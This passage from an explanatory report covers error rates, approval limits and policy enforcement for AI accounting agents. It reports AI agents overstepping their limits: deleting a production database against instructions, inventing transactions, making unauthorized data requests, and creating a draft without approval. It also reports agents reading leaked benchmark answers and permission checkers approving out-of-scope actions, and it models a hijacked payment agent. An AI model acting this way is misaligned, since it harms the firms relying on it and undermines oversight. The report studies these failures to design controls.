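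Those correlations come from simple classifiers that read the internal activations of 15 open-weight models judging true-or-false claims. The models' written answers were about as correlated. Changing the family made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim, because that depends heavily on each model's own error rate. The rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families, and a different type of classifier reversed the order. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Firm A should choose its checker mainly for accuracy and then test the pair on its own invoices.

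This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, but the two studies used different tasks. In Lu's study, the checkers read another model's worked solution, and models tended to favor solutions that resembled their own. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models only a claim, with no worked solution. A checker may therefore do better if it sees the invoice and the purchase order without the first agent's explanation.

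Buying better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an overlap of 87% on questions about Colombian law.

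Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The formula is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average error correlation. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Panels of people were about twice as independent.

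A firm also can't reliably predict how often every member of a panel will fail at once by testing the members in pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. That was about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs, although it rests on only 17 such failures.

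None of these experiments used invoices, so the exact figures won't carry over to accounting. But missing information is an obvious source of shared error in accounting. A second model that saw only the bank line would probably also have coded the switchboard upgrade to repairs, as would any others added after it. Giving the checker the property records would help more than switching to another company's model.

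### An AI manager with spending authority

Anthropic has tried something close to this arrangement in a real but very small business. In *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a shop in the company's office. Claudius gave away too many discounts and free items, so for the second phase Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval.

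Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue just as discounts had. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

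Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suspects this may have been in spite of the chief executive. It gives more credit to better tools and to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third agent that made only custom merchandise also worked well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role.

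The results from one shop aren't conclusive, because Anthropic changed several things at once, the models are more than a year old, and the customers were colleagues who enjoyed trying to trick them. The eight-to-one approval rate doesn't by itself show that the supervisor was too lenient, since most requests in a well-run business may deserve approval. But the refunds are a warning for accounting. Discounts fell while the same generosity continued as refunds, so a finance team that tracked only discounts would have thought the supervisor was working.

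### What an AI checker can be trusted with

Firms that use an AI checker should at least run it on a different model from the agent it checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises firms to find out which agents share a base model and to consider diversifying, especially where one model verifies another's work. It also recommends checking the final result against the original request, because the result can be wrong even when every agent does its own part correctly.

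Even with better models, a second agent can't fully replace a second person. Segregation of duties works among people partly because a fraud needs two of them to conspire, and each could lose a job or go to prison. Agents don't face those penalties, and if one administrator configures both the approver and the checker, a single dishonest person can change both.

A second agent should therefore not count as the separate party for any of the strong conflicts in the table. It is useful as a filter before a person's approval, provided the person gets enough information to make a real decision. Ordinary software is often a better partner for an agent. A short program that blocks any payment to bank details changed in the past week will miss many frauds, but the wording of an invoice cannot change what it blocks.

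### When there aren't enough people

Firm B has only a volunteer treasurer and an agent, but a purchase needs three parties. Small organizations usually use compensating controls, checks that make up for a separation they don't have enough people for. Most commonly, an owner, or a board member in a charity, reads the bank statement every month.

Suppose the chair of Firm B's board agrees to spend an hour a month on the work. The firm can then divide the duties so that no one holds two strongly conflicting ones. The agent approves routine invoices and prepares the bank reconciliation, which is the moderate conflict in the table. The treasurer releases the payments. The chair approves new suppliers and any change of bank details, which may come up only a few times a year, and reads the bank statement to compensate for the agent's two roles.

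The chair should get the statement directly from the bank. If the agent downloads and summarizes it, the chair is relying on the agent to check the agent's own work. The chair also needs to know what to look for, such as unfamiliar payees, round sums and repeated amounts. Two payments of $3,800 to the boxes supplier would stand out, and the charity could ask for its money back.

If the chair has no time, an outside bookkeeper can do the reconciliation. The bank may be able to require a second person's approval for payments above a set amount, or to cap the total that leaves the account in a day. A cap is particularly useful with an agent because it holds even if somebody misconfigures the accounting software.

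Someone reading a statement can find a bad payment only after the money has gone, so monthly checks can expose the charity to up to a month of false payments. Weekly checks would cut that to about a week.

The bank statement won't show a bill that nobody recorded, or a genuine payment charged to the wrong grant. It may not show altered bank details either, because the payment can still carry the real supplier's name. To catch those, someone has to phone the supplier before the first payment to the new account, using a number the charity already had.

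Firm B must still meet its outside obligations, even if the chair has read every statement for ten years. If the charity's bank mandate requires two signatories, two people must sign.

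## How can a tolerance for unattended actions be expressed in numbers?

Once a firm has set aside the unattended actions that its bank, the law or segregation of duties forbids, it can assess the rest in monetary terms. Reviewing an invoice costs staff time, and skipping the review costs money when the agent is wrong. The break-even error rate is the rate at which a review costs as much as the losses it prevents. If an agent errs less often than that, reviewing its work costs more than it saves.

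### The break-even error rate

For example, the agent might post the $3,800 invoice for boxes twice. Besides the agent's error rate, the calculation needs five numbers, all invented for this example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | loss from an error that nobody ever catches | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| *K* | cost of correcting an error late | $150 | $150 |
| *r* | cost of reviewing one invoice | $6 | $6 |
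| *q* | share of errors the reviewer catches | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *d* | share of errors that later checks catch | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Let *p* be the share of invoices the agent gets wrong. Without a review, later checks still catch some of the errors, at a cost of *K* each, and the rest cost *L* each. An error therefore costs (1 − *d*)*L* + *dK* on average, and an invoice costs *p* times that. A review removes a share *q* of this cost, so it is worth paying for when

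*p* × *q* × ((1 − *d*)*L* + *dK*) > *r*

The break-even error rate is the value of *p* that makes the two sides equal. The formula leaves out the cost of fixing an error at review, which is small because correcting a draft usually takes a minute.

At Firm A, an unreviewed error costs 0.4 × $3,800 + 0.6 × $150 = $1,610 on average. The reviewer catches 80% of errors, so a review saves $1,288 per error, and the break-even error rate is $6 / $1,288, or about 0.47%. At Firm B, which rarely checks supplier statements, an unreviewed error costs $3,070 on average, and the break-even rate is about 0.24%.

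An agent that errs on 0.3% of invoices should therefore run unattended at Firm A but ask first at Firm B. Reviewing 1,000 invoices would cost either firm $6,000. It would save Firm A about $3,900 and Firm B about $7,400. Firm B has only forty such invoices a year, though, so reviewing them all would leave the charity only about $55 better off.

The whole difference between the firms comes from *d*. *K* hardly matters in this example, since cutting it to $30 would raise Firm A's rate only from 0.47% to 0.49%.

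Suppose Firm B's treasurer approves invoices without really reading them and catches only one error in five. The break-even rate rises to almost 1%, so by the formula the agent should now run unattended. This happens because the review is no longer worth $6, even though the agent is no safer than before. The charity should either improve the review or spend the time on supplier statements.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer and the later checks catch errors independently. That is doubtful for duplicates, which are easy to spot both in a list of invoices and on a supplier's statement. If both tend to catch the same errors, a review saves less than the formula implies, and the true break-even rate is higher.

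Each kind of error needs its own calculation. If confusing two of Firm A's packaging accounts costs at most $20, the agent could miscode more than a third of the invoices before reviewing them would save money.

### From an error rate to a dollar limit

Finance teams usually write their rules in dollars. A firm that knows *p* can solve the same formula for *L* and find the largest invoice that the agent should post unattended:

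*L* = (*r* / (*pq*) − *dK*) / (1 − *d*)

With an error rate of 0.3%, the limit is about $6,000 at Firm A and $3,100 at Firm B, so the $3,800 invoice is under Firm A's limit but over Firm B's.

These limits assume that a firm loses the whole invoice amount when an error occurs and that later checks work equally well on invoices of every size. Many firms check large invoices more closely, which would justify a higher limit. The firms might instead state their tolerances as rates, such as up to four duplicate postings per thousand invoices at Firm A and up to two at Firm B.

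### How much does risk aversion add?

Suppose the vendor improves the agent until it posts only 0.2% of invoices twice. That is below both break-even rates, but Firm B's treasurer may still want to see every invoice. Risk aversion is one possible explanation. The formula compares averages, but a cautious organization will pay extra to avoid the chance of a large loss.

Decision analysts often model this caution with exponential utility:

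*U*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*/*R*)

Here *x* is a gain or loss in dollars and *U* is how much it matters to the firm. The curve is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $1,000 hurts more than winning $1,000 helps. *R* is also in dollars, and a smaller *R* means a more cautious firm. Decision analysts call *R* the firm's risk tolerance. It describes the firm's attitude to money in general, whereas a tolerance in COSO's sense applies to one objective.

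The decision analyst Ronald Howard suggested a way to find *R* with a single question, which Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* reproduces. Imagine a 50-50 gamble that either wins *x* dollars or loses half of *x*. What is the largest *x* at which the firm would still play? The answer is approximately *R*. (With exponential utility, it is exactly 0.96*R*.)

Some finance directors may find it easier to think about losses alone. *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss* shows that *R* is about a third of the most a firm would accept a 1-in-20 chance of losing, however large the possible gain. The fraction is about a third because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

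Suppose a firm's answers put *R* at $1 million. For a small gamble, the amount it would pay beyond the expected loss to avoid the risk is roughly the variance of the outcome divided by 2*R* (Smith, 2004, *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*). With an error rate of 0.3%, and assuming nobody recovers the money, the variance for the boxes invoice is 0.003 × 0.997 × 3,800², or about 43,200. Dividing by $2 million gives about two cents, so risk aversion adds almost nothing to the expected loss of $11.40.

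An *R* of $1 million is cautious for a sizable company. Howard interviewed top executives and typically found an *R* of about one-sixth of the book value of the company's equity, so an *R* of $1 million would correspond to about $6 million of equity. Smith argues that large companies should be far more tolerant than that, because each shareholder bears only a small part of any loss. Someone who owns a thousandth of Firm A and has a personal *R* of $100,000 would want the firm to behave as if its *R* were $100 million.

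Firm B has no shareholders to share a loss. If its *R* were only $20,000, the premium on the boxes invoice would be about a dollar. That could change a close decision, but it wouldn't explain a flat refusal. Risk aversion matters more for large payments because the premium grows roughly with the square of the amount. Even with an *R* of $1 million, the premium on a $380,000 payment is more than $200.

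An organization that refuses to allow small unattended payments must therefore have other reasons, and several are good. One is fraud. The formula treats *p* as a stable frequency, but a fraudster who learns that invoices under $3,000 go through unattended will send invoices for $2,900. Another is an outside rule, such as a law or a bank mandate. A third is accountability, since a treasurer has to explain each payment to the board and may not be willing to answer for one that nobody looked at.

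Accountability can also make a manager more cautious than the organization needs. Smith notes that incentive pay can lead managers to avoid risks that shareholders would take. A manager may lose a bonus for letting a bad payment through but gain nothing for the time saved on a thousand good ones. When a manager asks to review everything, the firm should find out whether the manager is worried about the firm's losses or their own.

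### Errors that repeat

The two-cent premium is also based on the assumption that errors on different invoices are unrelated. This is roughly true of a clerk's typing errors, but an agent that misunderstands how a supplier numbers its invoices may post every invoice from that supplier twice.

If Firm A has 1,000 invoices of $3,800 each, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of being duplicated, it should expect about three duplicates, costing $11,400 before any recoveries. If there is instead a 0.3% chance that a single fault duplicates all of them, the expected loss is still $11,400, but the firm could lose $3.8 million. With an *R* of $1 million, the premium for the whole set rises from about $22 to about $112,000. Risk aversion therefore justifies much more caution about faults that can affect a whole batch than about errors on single invoices.

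A limit on each invoice can't stop this, because every invoice in the batch is below it. The firm also needs a cumulative cap, which limits the total value or number of unattended actions over a period or within a group. Once the agent reaches the cap, its next action has to wait for a person.

A sensible cap depends on how much the firm would accept losing to one fault before anyone noticed it. Suppose Firm A would accept losing $40,000 per supplier and finds duplicates only through its monthly statement check. Each month, the agent could then post ten invoices for boxes unattended, but would have to ask about the eleventh. If the firm checked statements weekly, it could apply the same $40,000 cap weekly.

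The cap should cover actions that are likely to fail together. A misread numbering scheme affects one supplier, so a cap per supplier would contain it. A bad software update could affect every supplier at once, so a firm with 300 suppliers would also need an overall cap.

### Counting dollars or counting payments

The possible loss can also depend on whether a cap counts dollars or payments. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this choice for payment batches in which a few recipients may change at the last minute. In accounting, this could happen when a supplier changes its bank details just before a payment run.

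In their example, an agent must make payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients and one alternative recipient for each payment, but allows at most one switch to an alternative. The business then decides to switch the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify this decision, and an attacker who has taken over the agent can make any payment the payer approved in advance.

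A cap on the value of switched payments must be at least 12 units, or it would block the legitimate switch. With a 12-unit cap, the attacker can send the 12-unit payment to the old recipient and switch all three smaller payments, which also total 12 units, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the cap instead allows only one switched payment, the attacker can still misdirect the 12-unit payment but can switch only one of the smaller ones, so 16 units go to the wrong recipients.

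Any cap that brought the loss below 16 units would also block at least one legitimate batch, because this attack looks identical to the payment system to a normal batch in which the business has switched one of the smaller payments.

ActWithin, the resulting method, sets one shared limit on the number of switched payments and calculates the worst case. If switching a recipient never changes the amount, the calculation is simple enough for a spreadsheet. With two switches allowed, the most money that can go to the wrong recipients is the total of the four largest payments in the batch, and with three, it is the total of the six largest.

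Counting payments often has only a small advantage over a dollar cap. It reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% in batches of 16 to 64 simulated payments, with switches allowed for a quarter of them, and by under 3% in a set of payment scenarios that kept their original structure. If all the payments are equal, it makes no difference.

Zheng and colleagues assume a hijacked agent, but their limit also covers an agent that hasn't been hijacked and picks the wrong version of an approved payment, because an attacker could have picked the same one. The limit doesn't protect a firm that approves a fraudster's bank details as the alternative version. They also don't estimate how often such attacks happen, so the limit is a maximum loss and can't replace *p* × *L* in the break-even formula.

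Mix-ups between versions happen even without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York in which someone cashed an original check before the university stopped it. The university never recovered the resulting $544 duplicate payment. A firm that can confirm the current version of a payment before it is due should do that instead, because it removes this risk.

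### When an error costs a fine

So far, *L* has been the amount of an invoice. An error in a tax record may instead lead to a fine, so its expected cost depends on how likely the firm thinks an audit is.

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, built a test called malha that uses Brazilian fines to price errors. It generates a year of invoices, ledger entries and tax filings for a synthetic company and plants defects in them for an agent to find. Each missed defect costs the statutory penalty, and for some kinds of defect part or all of that cost depends on the probability of an audit. Each false alarm costs 250 Brazilian reais of professional time. The agents in malha check books rather than keep them, but the test shows how much a ranking can depend on the assumed cost of an error.

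In the first runs, two AI agents and a conventional rules engine each checked 30 companies. The table shows how much more each agent cost per company than the rules engine, with 95% intervals. A negative figure means the agent was cheaper.

| Assumed audit probability | Gemini Hydrogen agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | R$5,087 (1,107 to 9,729) | R$5,417 (2,442 to 8,928) |
| 0.15 | R$2,682 (−2,044 to 7,902) | R$4,439 (1,219 to 8,133) |
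| 0.40 | −R$3,329 (−10,910 to 4,231) | R$1,993 (−2,981 to 6,965) |

If audits are rare, the rules engine is clearly cheaper than either agent. At an audit probability of 0.40, the Gemini agent costs less on average, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the result could be chance. The rules engine caught 93% of the defects that its rules could detect, but it had no rules for four kinds that require judgment, such as personal spending recorded as a business expense. The Gemini agent caught 58% of both sorts. Missed judgment defects cost more when audits are frequent, which favors the agent.

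Theodoro and Theodoro call these runs exploratory because the agents could open a file that exposed information about the planted defects, and in most of the runs they audited, the agents had read it. The leak probably helped the agents, so it is unlikely to explain the rules engine's lead when audits are rare, but it makes the Gemini agent's lead at 0.40 harder to trust.

The Gemini agent also failed repeatedly on the same companies, missing every defect in all three runs for 10 of the 30. Running the same agent again would not have helped, and a firm that treated misses as independent when estimating its losses would have underestimated the risk of a bad year.

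In later runs, also exploratory, a stronger rules engine checked 60 new companies with poor-quality scans, and an agent then looked for anything the rules had missed. The agent found 9 more real defects but raised 123 false alarms. On average, the combination was cheaper than the rules alone only if a false alarm cost less than about R$581. Even at R$250, the combination cost more than the rules alone for 45 of the 60 companies, because the average saving came from a few large catches.

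Stronger rules generally did better than the agents. On clean scans in an earlier set of companies, the rules lost R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. This somewhat overstates how well the rules work, because they searched for some of the same keywords that malha used to write the defects. Firms should still compare an agent with good conventional software as well as with a person.

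A firm may reasonably refuse to multiply a fine by the chance of an audit. A finance director who thinks audits are rare will calculate a low expected cost for a false tax filing, but the filing is unlawful however rare audits are. The firm can instead require approval for every tax filing and keep the formula for errors that cost only its own money.

### Why a benchmark score isn't *p*

A firm also needs a value for *p*, and published benchmarks are the easiest source. The newest scores are much better than those from early 2026. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks first on APEX-Accounting, meeting 71.5% of the expert grading criteria. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 70.4%, but the margin of error is nearly five points, so the order of the three is uncertain. The top score at the July launch was 56.4%, but it is hard to compare with the current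 scores because Mercor has since cut the test from 160 tasks to 100.

Meeting most of a task's criteria is easier than getting the whole task right. At launch, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested each model eight times on every task. No model completed more than 21.5% of the tasks perfectly in at least one attempt, or more than 2.6% in all eight. The newer models are probably more consistent, but even the best still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

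Scores are higher in *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, run by DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon passed 91.1% of its 101 tasks, and Argon passed 86.1% of them in all three of its runs. The best score in the first 2026 round, described in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, was 77.3%, and the best in a later round was 79.2%.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal et al., 2026) set a stricter test, in which models had to turn a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts into journal entries and an exactly correct balance sheet. The best of six models managed this 46% of the time, but all six are now well behind the leading models. Many of the mistakes were in the final addition. DeepSeek Chat got 7% of the balance sheets right by itself and would have got 47% right if ordinary software had totalled its entries. Accounting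 systems normally do that addition, so the low score may understate how well an agent would do inside one. A more serious worry is that, in a detailed test of one model, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. That would trouble any firm that requires a receipt for each entry.

A firm can't estimate *p* by subtracting one of these scores from 100%. For Gemini 4 Argon, that would give 8.9% on DualEntry's test and 28.5% on APEX-Accounting, and the same invoices can't have both error rates. Both figures are also far above Firm A's break-even rate of 0.47%, so Firm A would have to review everything if it used either one.

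The APEX-Accounting figure is probably too high for routine work, because experts wrote the tasks around deliberate traps, and most of Firm A's invoices for boxes contain none. Firm A also needs the error rate only for the invoices that the agent would post unattended, after the confidence threshold and other software checks have sent the doubtful ones to a person.

DualEntry's figure could be too low because DualEntry counts a score of 0.8 out of 1 as a pass on most kinds of task. It warns that a pass doesn't prove that every detail is correct. An invoice with the right amount but the wrong supplier would still be an error at Firm A.

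Such tests largely omit local policy. FinBalance fixes the accounting policies in advance so that every question has one right answer. A real firm may have unwritten exceptions, such as the one involving the trust that owned the building with the new switchboard. DualEntry says that its mix of tasks does not represent every company, industry or policy.

An overall score also combines jobs that need separate values of *p*. In DualEntry's first round, a model could score 92% on choosing an account for a transaction and only 30% to 40% on writing a journal entry. In the current round, Gemini 4 Argon is first overall but scores 75% on bank reconciliation, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 100%. Woosung Chun, DualEntry's chief financial officer, sensibly advises finance chiefs to ask vendors for error rates in their own types of work instead of an overall score, and this applies to DualEntry's products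 too.

Finally, the tests are too small to measure error rates this low. An agent that passed all 101 of DualEntry's tasks could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%, about six times Firm A's break-even rate. The scores are useful for choosing which models to try, but the firm has to estimate *p* from samples of its own transactions.

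## How are written policies turned into limits on the agent?

Calculating error rates and losses provides only some of the limits an agent needs. Most firms already have many of the others in written policies, but they wrote those policies for people, so someone has to translate them before software can apply them.

### The documents a firm already has

The delegation of authority is usually the best place to start because it already pairs roles with amounts. Purchasing and expense policies add conditions, such as three quotes for any order above $5,000 or a receipt for every meal. A coding guide lists which costs belong in which ledger accounts, and its exceptions are often the most useful part. A line assigning all building work to the trust's account might have prevented the switchboard error in Xero.

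Match tolerances are the differences that an accounting system ignores in a three-way match, such as a price up to 2% above the purchase order. Software can already apply these settings. But whoever chose them may have assumed that a clerk would still glance at every matched invoice, so a firm should find out why each tolerance has its current value before an agent relies on it.

These documents rarely mention agents, so the agent needs its own entry. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for recording who may authorize what, gives the example of Jane, who delegates some payments to an agent at a company called Acme. The record lists the approved suppliers, limits of $5,000 and $25,000, the currency, and a ban on passing the authority on. The agent may propose a $50,000 payment to a new supplier but can't execute it. Jane and a second person have to approve it, and their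 approval covers only that payment, leaving the agent's limits unchanged.

### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose Firm A's payment policy contains the sentence "Large or unusual payments need the controller's approval." (The controller runs the accounting department.) Turning this into a rule takes five steps.

The first step is to split the policy into statements with one condition each. For example, "large or unusual payments need approval" becomes "large payments need approval" and "unusual payments need approval". *QuadSentinel* (2025), a safety system for groups of agents, uses a language model to split a whole policy book this way, and experts can correct the result before it takes effect. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also keeps the original sentence beside each rule, so an auditor can trace a blocked payment back to the policy.

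The second step is to tie each word to a data field.

| Words | Field | What Firm A still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| large | payment amount | the threshold, and whether it applies to one invoice or to a supplier's total for the day |
| unusual | none | what the controller means by it |
| payments | calls to the *release payment* tool | whether refunds, payroll and transfers between the firm's own accounts count |
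| approval | an entry in the approval system | whether it must name the payee and amount, and when it expires |
| the controller's | the approver's role | who approves when the controller is away or entered the bill |

Only "large" seems to call for a number, but almost every word in the policy requires a decision that its author never had to make, because a clerk would have asked what was meant.

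Third, the firm has to settle conflicts between its policies. Its delegation of authority might let a purchasing manager approve payments up to $25,000, while the payment policy sends anything above $10,000 to the controller. Commonly, the most restrictive rule applies, so *never* overrides *ask* and *ask* overrides *allow*. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype for consumer agents that works this way. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called FORGE, in which a denial always overrides a permission.

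This principle is safe, but it makes exceptions harder to write. If Firm A exempts payroll taxes from the controller's approval through a separate *allow* rule, the *ask* rule will always override it. The exemption has to go inside the *ask* rule, which would then cover payments above $10,000 other than payroll taxes. The principle also doesn't settle who must approve when two *ask* rules name different approvers. Until someone decides, the cautious reading is that both must approve.

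Fourth, the firm decides what the agent does when no rule applies. FORGE leaves this choice to whoever installs it, while Yan's prototype asks the user. Asking is a sensible default for posting entries or making payments, though a firm would probably let the agent read most records without asking.

Data can also be missing. A rule that blocks payments to suppliers marked "unapproved" allows payment to a supplier whose status is blank, while a rule that blocks payments unless the supplier is marked "approved" stops it. Yu and colleagues prefer the second form for approvals for this reason.

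The last step is to enforce the rule at the tool call, after the agent has asked to release a payment but before any money moves. NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't create an approval by claiming to have one. Each approval covers one attempt, so the agent needs a new approval to retry a failed payment. When NOMOS blocks a call, it returns the rule and the policy sentence behind it, which lets the agent change its plan. At Firm A, the agent could then send the payment to the controller for approval.

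### What counts as unusual?

The controller probably means things like a first payment to a supplier, new bank details or an amount far above normal. Firm A can turn each of these into a test on a data field. If it treats anything over three times a supplier's median invoice as unusual, an invoice from the box supplier, which normally bills $3,800, would trigger the rule above $11,400.

Such a list will always miss something. An ordinary-sized bill for legal advice from the box supplier would pass every test, although the controller would certainly want to see it.

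A language model can help with what remains. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, lets a fixed rule include one plain-language condition that a dedicated model judges. Firm A could have the model judge whether an invoice describes something the supplier doesn't normally sell. The model should be able to require an extra approval but never waive one. If it misses an odd invoice, the payment still has to pass all the other tests.

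Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, recommends a similar division in general, using enforcement that gives the same result every time for precise policies and models for policies too vague for that. The two halves of the controller's sentence at Firm A therefore need different treatment.

Nobody can prove that the finished rule means the same thing as the original sentence. Under the standard proposed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the text and the formal rule must agree about every action in every situation the system can reach. But natural language is too ambiguous for anyone to check this directly. Palumbo and colleagues suggest two more modest checks, that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. Firm A could also show the controller thirty past payments and compare the controller's decisions with the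 rule's results. Any disagreement may mean that the rule is wrong or that the firm doesn't follow its written policy.

### Faults in translated rules

Language models can do much of the work of translating written policies into limits, but they make mistakes people might not expect. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the customer service policies of an airline and a retailer. Faults kept 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer from working properly.

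The retailer's policy, for example, required agents to authenticate a customer before doing anything else. The extracted rule blocked every tool until then, including the two that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have started. Some of the airline rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look something up. In accounting, a rule against processing anything for an unapproved supplier could block the form that submits the supplier for approval.

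Ordinary software can catch these faults by checking whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it, and whether each tool has the field that the rule reads. But a rule can pass both checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful cases. A firm can replay last year's payments in the same way before it switches a rule on.

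The rules should be replayed together, because two good rules can block each other. For example, Firm A might refuse an invoice until the supplier is approved, but refuse to approve the supplier until the firm has an invoice from them. The checks in NOMOS cover one rule at a time, so they would miss this conflict.

With the repaired rules, the share of actions that broke policy, among those that changed something, fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The agent completed no fewer tasks in either case. The agent ran on a fairly small model, so a stronger one would probably have broken fewer rules to begin with.

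Fixed rules can also block legitimate work. In a separate set of banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. At Firm A this would happen with every new supplier, so the rule should return *ask* rather than *never*.

### Instructions, checkers and fixed code

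A firm can put a rule in the agent's instructions, give it to a permission checker (here, a second model that reviews each proposed action), or write it as fixed code outside both models.

Instructions are the easiest limit to set up, but also the weakest. Baracaldo calls them "Pretty Please" enforcement because the agent may not comply, and cites an agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions not to change anything. In AccountingBench, models invented transactions even though Penrose had told them not to. Palumbo and colleagues compared instructions with fixed code in a group of agents that researches drug safety. With instructions alone, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests for US government drug data in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced the limit in code, they made none and still got the right answer every time. Telling an agent about its limits is also useful, because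 it then wastes less time on actions that the code will block.

Fixed code gives the same answer to the same facts, and in customer service tests FORGE's decisions typically took less than a millisecond. But fixed code can't judge what is unusual, and it works only if the facts it receives are accurate and every action passes through it. QuickBooks' account locks don't meet that last condition, because third-party apps can still post to locked accounts.

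Commercial products widely use permission checkers, which can interpret vague words but can also make wrong or inconsistent judgments. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Of the proposed systems, twelve tried to spare users work, eleven expressed their rules in a formal language, and twelve enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgment, but none did all three.

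The commercial agents mostly either asked for approval often or used a model reviewer that users had little control over. ChatGPT asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve one in advance. Its agent mode had no such settings for its remote browser. Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, but a model sometimes gave the approval instead of the user, and in one case Claude created an email draft without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a clear switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool at once, whereas a finance team would want it on for reading invoices and off for paying them.

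These general-purpose products may have changed since, and accounting software may do better. A firm choosing an accounting agent can still ask the vendor which of the three places each limit is in. It should also ask whether limits can be changed later, since most firms revise their approval limits from time to time. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed this, although the commercial agents did better.

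### When the checker has to guess

A permission checker can't apply a limit that nobody has given it. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 software maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. An action was out of scope if it affected anything that the task's answer key didn't permit. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorized actions.

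The main cause of the out-of-scope actions was missing information. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but didn't mention that some belonged to a colleague.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state its scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

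| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure for the original requests rose from 54% to 67% simply because its checker gave different answers the second time.

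Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, so the checkers weren't just becoming stricter. Using a stronger model did not bring the same improvement. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with a stronger checker only because that model refused to answer and the product treats a refusal as a block.

Some of the remaining errors occurred because the checker couldn't see earlier search results. A command to cancel a job may contain only an identifier, which doesn't show whose job it is. In a separate comparison of models with the scope stated, giving them those results cut the miss rate for job cancellations from 60% to 4%. Codex's checker sometimes classified an action as lacking authorization but approved it anyway because the likely harm was small. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk. For a firm, this would be like paying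 an unapproved bill because it was only $200.

The rates won't apply to accounting, because none of these tasks involved it and the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, but the cause probably will. If someone tells an agent to "clear the old supplier credits", neither the agent nor its checker can determine that this means the parent company's credits from before January. The added sentences were also complete because they came from the answer key, whereas a finance team's will have gaps.

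### Which tools does a rule cover?

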